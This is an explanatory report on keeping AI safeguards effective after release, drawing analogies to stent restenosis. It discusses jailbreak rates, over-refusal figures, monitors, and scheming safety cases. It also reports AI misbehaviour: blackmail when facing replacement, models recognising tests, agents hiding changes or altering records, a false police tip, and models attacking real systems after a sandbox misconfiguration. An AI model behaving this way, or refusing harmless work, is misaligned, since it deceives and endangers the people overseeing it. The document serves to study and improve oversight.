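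OpenAI reports that its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of two or three. But attackers do not choose their attempts at random, and the tests contain only attacks that OpenAI has thought of. Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which moves part of the work from people to computers.

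### Harmless requests refused

Drug-eluting stents prevent restenosis but can cause late clots, and AI safeguards also have side effects. One is over-refusal, where a model or filter refuses a harmless request. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, presumably because it had learned to treat the role-play style itself as a sign of danger. Ming and colleagues report that after retraining on both harmful and harmless role-play prompts, the filter caught just as many harmful prompts and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

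Even a filter with a low error rate can block many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 1,500 harmless ones, so roughly 15 of every 16 blocked requests are harmless. Sangfor's filter reached about these rates on gambling, but the test set included harmless requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Its error rate on ordinary conversation is probably much lower.

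OpenAI's tests on biology questions show how refusals changed from one model to the next. Dual-use requests could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. The percentages below come from difficult test questions put to the model without the filters that surround it.

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe requests | Unsafe answers, dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
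| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. Over the next two models, refusals of harmless requests almost disappeared, while unsafe answers to dual-use requests doubled. Of the AI evidence, this comes closest to a repair partly undone by its own side effect, in which a strict safeguard annoys legitimate users and the developer relaxes it. That cause is a guess, because OpenAI says only that it trained GPT-5.6 on cases where earlier models had refused too much or too little.

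Better training can apparently reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving a fixed filter's threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.2 on both severe and harmless requests, though slightly worse on dual-use ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

Refusals can also send people elsewhere. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and when they block a harmless request, OpenAI lets the user retry on a less capable model. An attacker can also switch to another company's model. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the safety of all of them depends heavily on the weakest. FAR.AI's price list makes this plausible but doesn't show how many attackers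 switch. If most do, a strong safeguard at one company moves part of the harm to another, and the first company would see only the improvement in its own records.

### Safety instructions that made groups worse

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* reports that safety instructions can produce the harm they are meant to prevent. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had noticed that some learn to speak convincingly about remorse without changing their behaviour, and suspected something similar in AI. The paper's four studies consist of 1,584 simulations in which groups of AI agents talked to one another.

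In the first study, Fukui varied how many of the ten agents in each group received safety instructions and measured unhealthy group behaviour with a combined index. With more instructed agents, the index fell by 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.8 in Japanese. The English result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), but the Japanese result is much less secure (p = 0.038) and would miss the usual 5% threshold after a standard correction for testing two languages.

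The second study extended the experiment to 16 languages. Safety instructions helped in eight and had either no effect or a harmful one in the other eight. Grouping those two outcomes may overstate how often the instructions backfired. Fukui then compared the results with an index of how readily people in different countries accept unequal power. The correlation was 0.47, which would account for about 22% of the variation between languages. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.064). The comparison is also imprecise because the index scores countries, and many languages are spoken in several.

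Another study tried to correct the problem by telling agents to act as individuals, but those agents became the main source of the unhealthy behaviour. This is the most direct evidence of a remedy making things worse, although it concerns only one kind of instruction in a simulated group.

The final study weakens the cultural explanation. Fukui repeated the experiment with three families of models. The benefit in English appeared in all of them, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. If Japanese text caused the reversal, the reversal should have appeared more widely. The results support the narrower conclusion that developers should not assume safety instructions tested in English will work in other languages. They provide little evidence about safety training, because the experiments varied written instructions and did not change the models' weights. They also do not establish Fukui's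 comparison with drivers who take more risks when they wear seat belts, since a worse outcome does not show that the agents were responding to a feeling of safety.

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) found a milder side effect in document review. Ten models looked for contradictions between distant sections of long documents, with the sections divided among five agents. Over five successive Anthropic models, the systems missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms on documents that had none. False alarms were seven times as common with Anthropic's models as with those of the other five developers. Fukui attributes both changes to a lower threshold for reporting a problem and links this to stronger safety training. The threshold could explain the pattern, but successive models also differ in their data and abilities, and Fukui devised this part of the analysis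 after seeing the results.

Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative, because the training favours any behaviour the monitor doesn't flag, whether or not that behaviour is safe.

### Tissue without an aim, opponents with one

In the pig experiments, worse injuries produced more new tissue, which is good evidence that the injury causes the growth. An equivalent test for AI would measure whether stronger safeguards attract more or better attacks. Sangfor's record and the AISI and FAR.AI tests don't measure this. They measure how often attacks succeed or how much effort they take, though they do show that successful methods accumulate and spread. Even if safeguards do provoke attackers, they can still do more good than harm, as the first stents did, because an attacker who now needs seven hours is worse off than one who needed 10 minutes.

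Restenosis is a poor model for the time course of attacks on AI safeguards. Tissue growth largely ends within months, and cells do not change methods after failing to block an artery or pass on what worked to cells in other patients. AISI's experts learned from their failures, and their success in round after round gives no sign that they were running out of methods.

Antibiotic resistance is a closer model. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes between species. As a result, a patient who has never taken the drug can catch an infection that already resists it. Similarly, a new model's safeguards can fail on the day of its release against a method that someone developed for an older model.

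This comparison also suggests combining safeguards with different weaknesses. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because few bacteria resist all of them. Similarly, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. If each layer lets 5% of attacks through, only 0.25% get past both when the failures are independent, but 5% do when the same attacks defeat both.

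Resistance to a safeguard could develop faster than resistance to a drug, because people can study a safeguard and target its weak points, while bacteria mutate at random. Developers can also respond faster. Sangfor retrained its filter in a day, while a new antibiotic takes years to develop. AISI points out that developers lose this advantage once a model's weights are public.

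## Measuring whether a fix still holds

A developer can retrain a filter within a day, but only after someone notices that it fails. Cardiologists found it hard to measure failures of angioplasty because they could not agree on what counted as one. By 1993, Serruys and colleagues had found at least 13 definitions of restenosis in published studies.

Serruys, Luijten and colleagues (1988), in *Incidence of restenosis after successful coronary angioplasty*, applied six definitions of restenosis to the same X-ray measurements. The X-rays came from 342 of 400 successfully treated patients, and were taken 30, 60, 90 or 120 days after balloon angioplasty. The restenosis rate varied widely with the definition, and the definitions often picked out different arteries. In a related analysis of 490 treated narrowings, the team compared three definitions: a blockage of at least half the diameter, a loss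 of more than half the acute gain, and a late loss of at least 0.72 mm. At least one definition applied to 153 narrowings (31%), but all three applied to only 43 (9%).

The third definition ignores the acute gain, so it can favour the worse result. Of the two openings compared earlier, it classifies the generous one as a failure and the modest one as a success, although the generous one left the artery wider.

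AI researchers make a similar choice when they turn graded answers into a failure rate. On a scale of harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting every answer above 1 gives a higher rate than counting only the 5s. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes the resulting confusion in studies of software that detects intruders on computer networks. One comparison ranks a method called random forest first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network, while two others rank neural networks first. Le argues that the contradiction comes mainly from test design, which can change the results by more than these small margins.

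Repeated measurements can show a trend only if the definition of failure stays the same. If a developer adopts stricter grading, staff should also regrade the stored answers from earlier tests.

### The effect of looking

Doctors can look for restenosis with an X-ray or wait for symptoms, and the two methods find different patients. In an early US registry, 24% of patients with restenosis on the X-ray after balloon angioplasty had no definite or probable angina, and 44% of the patients with angina had no restenosis. HMP Communications' *Late Loss and Target Lesion Revascularization* (2003), a course for doctors and nurses funded by the stent maker Cordis, explains that an artery often has to lose about 70% of its diameter before the patient feels anything.

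Relying on complaints to detect a weakened AI safeguard is like waiting for symptoms to detect restenosis. Someone who obtains instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain, and an angry user may be objecting to a sensible refusal.

Looking for failures changes what people do next. The American College of Cardiology's *Routine Angiographic Follow-up After PCI* (2017) summarizes ReACT, a trial that randomly assigned 700 treated patients to a planned X-ray after 8 to 12 months or to ordinary check-ups. In the first year, 12.8% of the X-ray group and 3.8% of the check-up group had another coronary procedure. After five years the figures were 19.6% and 18.1%, so the X-rays seem mostly to have led to earlier procedures. If researchers had compared two identical stents, but planned X-rays only for patients with the first, that stent could have looked three times worse after a year.

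An earlier trial found the same effect. *Does angiography six months after coronary intervention influence management and outcome?* (Ruygrok, Melkert and colleagues, 1999) reports that 44 of 357 patients with planned X-rays had repeat procedures between six and 12 months after treatment, compared with 21 of 349 patients without planned X-rays. More patients in the X-ray group also had angina at the six-month visit (21% against 15%), a difference the researchers suspect was due to bias.

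Planned follow-up X-rays may still help some patients. *Role of Routine Follow-up Coronary Angiography After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Misumida, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) combined five trials with 4,584 patients. Planned X-rays raised the odds of a repeat procedure by 73% but lowered the odds of a heart attack by 35%, with no clear effect on deaths. However, two of the trials assigned their first few hundred patients to X-rays and later ones to check-ups, rather than at random. In the other three, 25 of 1,237 patients with planned X-rays had a heart attack, compared with 34 of 1,227 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to The Hospitalist, ReACT's researchers advised against routine X-rays in everyday care but thought them acceptable in early trials of important new devices.

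A better monitor can make an AI system look less safe even when the system has improved. Suppose a system takes 1,000 harmful actions a month and its monitor detects 10% of them. The developer then reduces the harmful actions to 500 and installs a monitor that detects 40%. The recorded total rises from 100 to 200, although the system takes half as many harmful actions. Training a model against its monitor can have the opposite effect and make the system look safer than it is. To guard against both errors, the developer can run the old and new monitors on the same sample of activity and have people check a random share of what neither flagged.

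### What late loss predicts

Late loss is a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for a slower or rarer outcome. *Angiographic Surrogate End Points in Drug-Eluting Stent Trials* (Pocock, Lansky and colleagues, 2008) tested it on 5,381 patients from 11 trials. Late loss at six to nine months strongly predicted which patients needed a repeat procedure within a year. A trial that measures late loss needs far fewer patients than one that counts repeat procedures, because late loss can be measured in every re-examined artery and few arteries need another procedure.

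Late lumen loss, the amount an artery has renarrowed by the follow-up X-ray, predicts repeat procedures less well when every stent performs well. *Angiographic late lumen loss revisited* (Asano, Serruys and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,426 patients with drug-eluting stents. Over the four years after the X-ray, 24.6% of patients whose arteries had renarrowed by more than 0.50 mm needed a repeat procedure, compared with 4.6% of the others. Differences below 0.50 mm predicted almost nothing. Across 40 studies of drug-eluting stents, the average loss was only 0.23 mm, so comparing two good stents by late loss reveals little. An AI safety test similarly loses its value for comparing models once they all score close to 100%.

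A more serious limit is that late loss may not warn of clots. *Lower levels of in-stent late loss are not associated with the risk* (Rivero, Moreno and colleagues, 2008) found no clear link between late loss and clotting in 26 trials of drug-eluting stents with 8,971 patients. The analysis included only 73 clots, 15 of them more than a month after treatment. No trial followed patients beyond a year, so the analysis could not address the very late clots that caused alarm in 2006. There is also little reason to expect late loss to warn of such clots, since a stent can have no late loss even if much of its metal is not yet covered by tissue.

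A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another. *Appropriate Surrogate Endpoint in Drug-Coated Balloon Trials for Coronary Artery Diseases* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the evidence for late loss as a surrogate is weaker for drug-coated balloons than for stents.

A model's refusal rate on harmful test requests is also a surrogate. It may predict how often the model helps people who openly ask for something dangerous, but there is no reason to expect it to predict whether the model will encourage a delusion. The internal lead of refusal over compliance, which Guo and colleagues studied, is a finer measurement that might give earlier warning, because it could shrink before the model starts answering harmful requests. Before relying on it, developers would need to show that it predicts failures in use, as Pocock and colleagues did for late loss.

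### Designing the follow-up

Cardiologists set the dates of follow-up examinations in advance, so that symptoms do not determine which patients they measure or when. Studies must also measure patients at the same time after the procedure if their results are to be compared. HMP Communications reports that repeat procedures increase by about 70% between six and 12 months, so a stent judged at six months looks better than an equally good one judged at 12. Developers should test an AI model after every round of training and every change to the filters, and also on fixed calendar dates, because users and attackers change even when the model does not.

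A control group shows what would have happened without the new treatment. Few developers could justify leaving some users unprotected, but they can compare a new filter with the old one. Both filters process the same requests, but only one can block them, and staff check the cases where the results differ. For fine-tuning, the control can be a copy of the model that received the later training but not the safety training, as in Plaut's experiments.

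Researchers must also account for every patient they started with. In the US registry, 557 of 665 successfully treated patients returned for an X-ray, and 187 of them (34%) had restenosis. The true rate could have been anywhere from 28%, if none of the 108 missing patients had it, to 44%, if all of them did. An AI developer loses track of people who leave after a bad experience, accounts that it closes and tasks that crash. Failures may be more common in each of these groups than among the users who stay. The problem is worse for published weights, because the developer does not even know how many copies are in use.

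Follow-up must last longer than the slowest known failure took to develop. Trials that ended after a year could not detect clots that formed later, and problems in stented arteries continue at about 2% a year for at least five years. Nobody knows how long follow-up needs to last for AI safeguards. Developers can start with the time the slowest recorded failure took to develop and add the time it took someone to discover it.

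### Old requests and new ones

Restenosis rates depend heavily on which patients are in a trial. HMP Communications gives the example of a bare-metal stent with a rate of 25% in one trial and 10% in another, because patients in the second trial had shorter narrowings and wider arteries, and fewer of them had diabetes. *Robustness of late lumen loss in discriminating drug-eluting stents*, a review of many trials, concludes that late lumen loss is more reliable than restenosis rates for comparing stents across studies.

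AI developers can remove the effect of a changing mix of requests more directly with a frozen test, which repeats the same requests with the same settings and grading. If the failure rate rises, the safeguard has changed. But a frozen test cannot detect new kinds of attacks or uses, so developers also need fresh tests that use a random sample of recent requests or newly written attacks. If the failure rate rises on a fresh test, either the safeguard or the requests may have changed.

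Running the old and new versions of the safeguard on both sets of requests separates the two causes. The failure rates in this table are invented.

| | January's requests | July's requests |
|---|---|---|
| January's safeguard | 2% | 5% |
| July's safeguard | 3% | 7% |

A developer who used only the frozen test would see the failure rate rise from 2% to 3%, while one who looked only at current use would see it rise from 2% to 7%. The table shows that January's safeguard would have failed on 5% of July's requests, so changed use accounts for three of the five extra points. The weakening of the safeguard accounts for the other two, compared with one point on the old requests.

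A developer can store a copy of a model's weights and filters in January and test it alongside the July version. Cardiologists can't do the same with an artery, because its January state no longer exists. A customer can repeat the January test on the old version only if the company keeps that version available. Replaying long conversations from July on the January copy needs extra care, because the users were responding to the July model.

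### Tests that models have learned

A test whose questions never change becomes less informative with age. Once the test is public, its questions can end up in the text used to pretrain the next model, and developers may train on similar examples. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the test. Developers can check by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does clearly worse on the new questions, the old score was too high.

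Anthropic's blackmail tests show that an improvement can be hard to interpret. In 2025 the company placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated workplace where it faced replacement or conflicting goals. The model attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company later said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

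The improvement on blackmail may be real, but the tests had also become harder to trust. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized tests without mentioning it. Anthropic has since described other scenarios in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. These results are compatible with the improvement on blackmail, but they show that success on the original scenarios does not rule out related misconduct.

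A model can appear to improve only because it recognizes more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%. If its successor recognizes 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real situations is the same. Researchers could detect the problem in Haiku because the model wrote about it, but AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes that reasoning less complete as evidence.

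### No failures in 3,000 tests

Serious failures are often so rare that testing finds none. If a safeguard fails with probability p, independently each time, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

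Suppose a service has a billion weekly users who each make one request of the tested kind every week. If the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it can't rule out a million failures a week, though the true number might be zero. Lowering that upper limit to 1,000 failures a week would take about three million tests without a failure.

Most users never make a dangerous request, so the relevant group is usually smaller. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, which would be 1.5 million people on a service of this size. If each had one such exchange a week, 3,000 tests of those exchanges without a failure would still be consistent with up to 1,500 bad replies a week.

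The calculation also assumes that each test provides new information. Anthropic's blackmail tests were many similar variants of three basic scenarios. At the extreme, if all variants of a scenario pass or fail together, 3,000 variants count as only three independent tests, and three passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

Detecting a change in the failure rate is harder than setting a limit on it. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, a developer would expect three failures in the first 3,000 tests and six in the next 3,000, a difference that often occurs by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the developer would need about 23,500 tests on each occasion. Stent researchers had the same difficulty with late clots. MDedge reports that a conclusive comparison of two kinds of drug-eluting stent would have needed several thousand patients.

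Searching existing records can find failures that a small sample would miss. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during safety tests and attacked real systems (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Even if ten transcripts recorded these attacks, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including one. But all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, so a search that began with those tests would have found them much sooner.

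### A false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in a form saying it might have information about the case. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

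Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that this group of cases had minimal effects. The spam filter may have prevented worse effects, but it also removed a chance to discover the problem. The tip looked like ordinary junk in the police's records, and no detective read it or asked who had sent it.

Such delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a system causes ten incidents a month and each takes 81 days to come to light. At the end of September, the developer would know of only about three of July's ten incidents and none from August or September. A chart of known incidents by the month in which they happened would show a steep fall, although nothing had improved. Developers should therefore record when each incident happened and when someone discovered it, and treat the latest totals as provisional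 until the usual delay has passed.

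## Upkeep of safeguards after release

Once someone notices a failure, the developer has to repair the safeguard and start looking for the next failure, because a repair made for one threat gives little protection against another. Developers describe this work in public documents, but some commit the company to much more than others.

### What developers commit to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. These protections include filters, limits on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding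 ways around the protections.

Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as strong as its first version. A filter that only meets this fixed minimum will let more attacks through as new methods spread, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Each report describes the safeguards, how well they work, and any notable departures from what the last report described. The information can be 30 days old at publication, so just before a new report appears, the public may be relying on a description that is seven months old.

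Two events trigger an extra analysis between regular reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Both triggers concern new capabilities, so a filter that stops working against a new attack would not prompt an extra analysis. Anthropic would generally disclose that change in the next regular report.

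Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable, and its chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from its public version, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

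OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) is much less specific. It describes four stages of safety work, and in the last, after release, OpenAI monitors use and takes "appropriate actions". It lists real-time filters, human reviewers, a bug bounty and reports on people who misuse the models. It gives no schedule for new assessments and names no event that would require one. The document is a short public summary, so these omissions are weak evidence of what OpenAI does in practice. OpenAI did turn the sandbox escapes of July 2026 into new tests.

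*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar passage from what appears to be Google DeepMind's framework, which says the company's safeguards and the arguments for them "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The evaluation praises the idea but asks what would make an update necessary, and scores this part of the framework at 23%. The company also says it may test for dangerous abilities more often, or change the score that raises an alarm, if progress is too fast for its safety margin. Both statements use "may", so neither commits the company to act.

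### Retraining and rollback

Plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page and called non-binding, describe the repair work in more detail. Slower, more thorough monitoring supplements the real-time filters. Regular updates to those filters use the monitoring results, along with the results of bug bounties and staged attacks by staff and outsiders. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, staff retrain the filters and test them before use. If that takes too long, they can change the model's instructions in the meantime.

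Anthropic expects that it may one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounties and other current tests can imitate, so in February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October. An automated attacker is useful for upkeep because staff can run it again after every change. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and matching these participants doesn't guarantee that the system will find the jailbreaks next year's participants would. The company has since taken the goal off its list and promises to set new goals as it meets old ones.

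Retraining a safeguard to maintain it can also damage it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a course on secure AI systems, compares two approaches. Small updates are quick but can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Full retraining on old and new data costs more but avoids the faults that build up over many small updates. Many organizations alternate between the two. Sangfor instead retrains its small filter from the base model every time, which takes less than a day, but nobody could do that with a leading chatbot.

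The chapter also recommends keeping old versions so that staff can restore one if an update goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025, and it worked because the update itself had caused the model to flatter users. Rollback only fixes problems that an update caused. If attackers have found a new method or users have brought new problems, the old version will be exposed to them too, probably with fewer defences.

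In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested an automatic way to decide when a filter needs repair. A small statistical model called a probe reads the filter's internal activations and estimates the chance that its verdict conflicts with the developer's written policy. One probe handles exchanges the filter passes and another those it blocks, because wrong passes and wrong blocks produce different activations. The software counts doubtful verdicts and raises an alarm when their number stays too high for too long. Staff then label some recent exchanges and retrain the probes, which can overrule the filter. They retrain the filter only if retraining the probes doesn't fix the problem within a fixed labelling budget.

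The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a published guardrail model, and gradually added exchanges from ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on, running the test ten times per category. The alarm went off in all 100 runs. The less demanding repair restored the earlier performance in 79 of them, and would have done so in 87 if it had used all the available data. The other cases needed the more demanding retraining.

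By the time the alarm went off in the median run, however, the new category already made up 11.5% of all exchanges. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, a share 230 times smaller. The software adds up evidence over time, so a smaller, steady increase might eventually trigger the alarm. A rare and dangerous use could still go unnoticed for a long time and would need its own monitor.

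### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have to argue that a system is safe before they may run it. The written argument, with its evidence, is called a safety case. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch one for AI. They define it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three parts:

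chance of an unacceptable outcome = chance that the system can scheme × chance that it will, if it can × chance that it then causes the outcome.

Suppose the three chances are 50%, 10% and 2%, which multiply to 0.1%. If the controls around the system weaken and the last chance rises to 20%, the product rises to 1%, even though the system's abilities and goals haven't changed. Balesni and colleagues warn that real estimates of these chances would probably be badly wrong, and they use the formula mainly to organize the argument. A developer can try to show that any one of the three chances is low.

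An argument that the system can't scheme holds as long as the system's weights and tools stay the same, but it can't be reused for a more capable successor. An argument that the controls would stop a scheming system depends on those controls working every day, so someone has to maintain them. Balesni and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, including its use inside the company before release. They also point out that nobody had yet confirmed many of the necessary assumptions.

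Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organized in much the same way. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another claim is based partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which becomes less relevant as new models differ more from them. The company lists what could undermine its argument, including models recognizing tests more often than it believes and abilities changing suddenly with scale.

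A developer can tie a safety case to a measurement, so that the case lapses if conditions change. In Sandoval and Topcu's limited version of this, the developer commits to a minimum rate at which the filter's verdicts agree with the written policy, and the monitor checks for signs that the rate is falling. Developers could do the same for larger claims by naming, for each assumption, the observation that would refute it, who looks for that observation, and the date when the evidence expires. Without these details, a promise to update the case "if necessary" is hard to check.

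Systems that improve themselves need a further trigger for reassessment. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that when the method of making updates changes, the tests and safeguards for later updates need to be reassessed. In an experiment they describe, faulty test tasks led an agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. The fault persisted through further rounds of improvement on clean tests, so repeating only the latest test would not have revealed it.

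### Safety debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save work now but create more work later. Safety debt is the same idea applied to evaluations. Each new model, tool or group of users makes some earlier test results less reliable, and if nobody repeats the tests, the developer relies on increasingly outdated evidence. Developers have a reason to let this happen, because they need test results to release a new model but can keep an old one in use without repeating its tests.

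Overdue safety tests accumulate quickly. Suppose a company supports six models, has ten important safety tests for each, and wants results no more than three months old. It must run 240 tests a year. If its staff can run only 60, they can repeat each test only once a year, and the average result will be six months old.

Some tests are also too slow to keep up with new models. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company completed one round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay did little harm, and careful tests twice a year may well be better than hurried ones four times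 a year, but the new interval was based on how long good tests take rather than how fast the models were changing.

Developers do not have to clear the whole backlog of repeat tests. Retesting a withdrawn model serves no purpose, and a frozen model will give much the same answers to an old test. Developers can save effort by focusing on the tests whose conditions have changed most. OpenAI also reduces the backlog when it runs a new test on older models for comparison, as it did with its simulated conversations about self-harm.

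### Legal duties

Some of this upkeep is now required by law. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The table lists the main duties after release.

| Rule | Regular upkeep | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring throughout the system's life | 15 days, or 2 to 10 for the gravest |
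| EU code of practice, the most powerful general-purpose models | Updated safety report at least every six months for a company's most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of the company's framework, and regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yearly review of the company's framework | 72 hours |

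High-risk systems under the EU Act include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force. The code of practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

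The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they would not have sped up the discovery of the false murder tip in Philadelphia. A company that monitors poorly finds fewer incidents and can report all of them on time. The duty to monitor therefore matters more than the length of the deadline, but Europe has delayed that duty for high-risk systems.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers can revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so a change to its voluntary policy does not by itself change what the law requires of it.

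The FDA, which approved the stents, takes another approach to medical devices that contain AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software each time, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

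The plan settles in advance which updates are routine, a question that Anthropic and Google DeepMind largely leave to their own later judgement. Such a plan would be harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer can't list every use. The plan covers only changes to the software, so if a hospital starts to see different patients, the manufacturer must notice any resulting problem through monitoring.

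### When upkeep lapses

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment it had made in 2023 not to build or release models that could do catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still included this commitment in May 2025. Many readers apparently took it to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were meant to force developers to work urgently on safeguards.

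Anthropic gave three main reasons when it announced the change. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped. And some of the protections needed for more capable models, such as security against the most skilled state hackers, might be impossible for one company to provide. It also argued that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

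In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust and asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also note that Anthropic's new reports rely mostly on what the company says about itself.

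On balance, though, Williams and Freund viewed the change fairly positively, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old promise was never absolute, since the policy let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause.

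In February, Anthropic gave up its promise that, whatever competitors did, it would add stronger safeguards before its models became more dangerous. It did not weaken any existing safeguard, but this is still a loss of upkeep, because a safeguard of constant strength covers less of the risk as capabilities grow.

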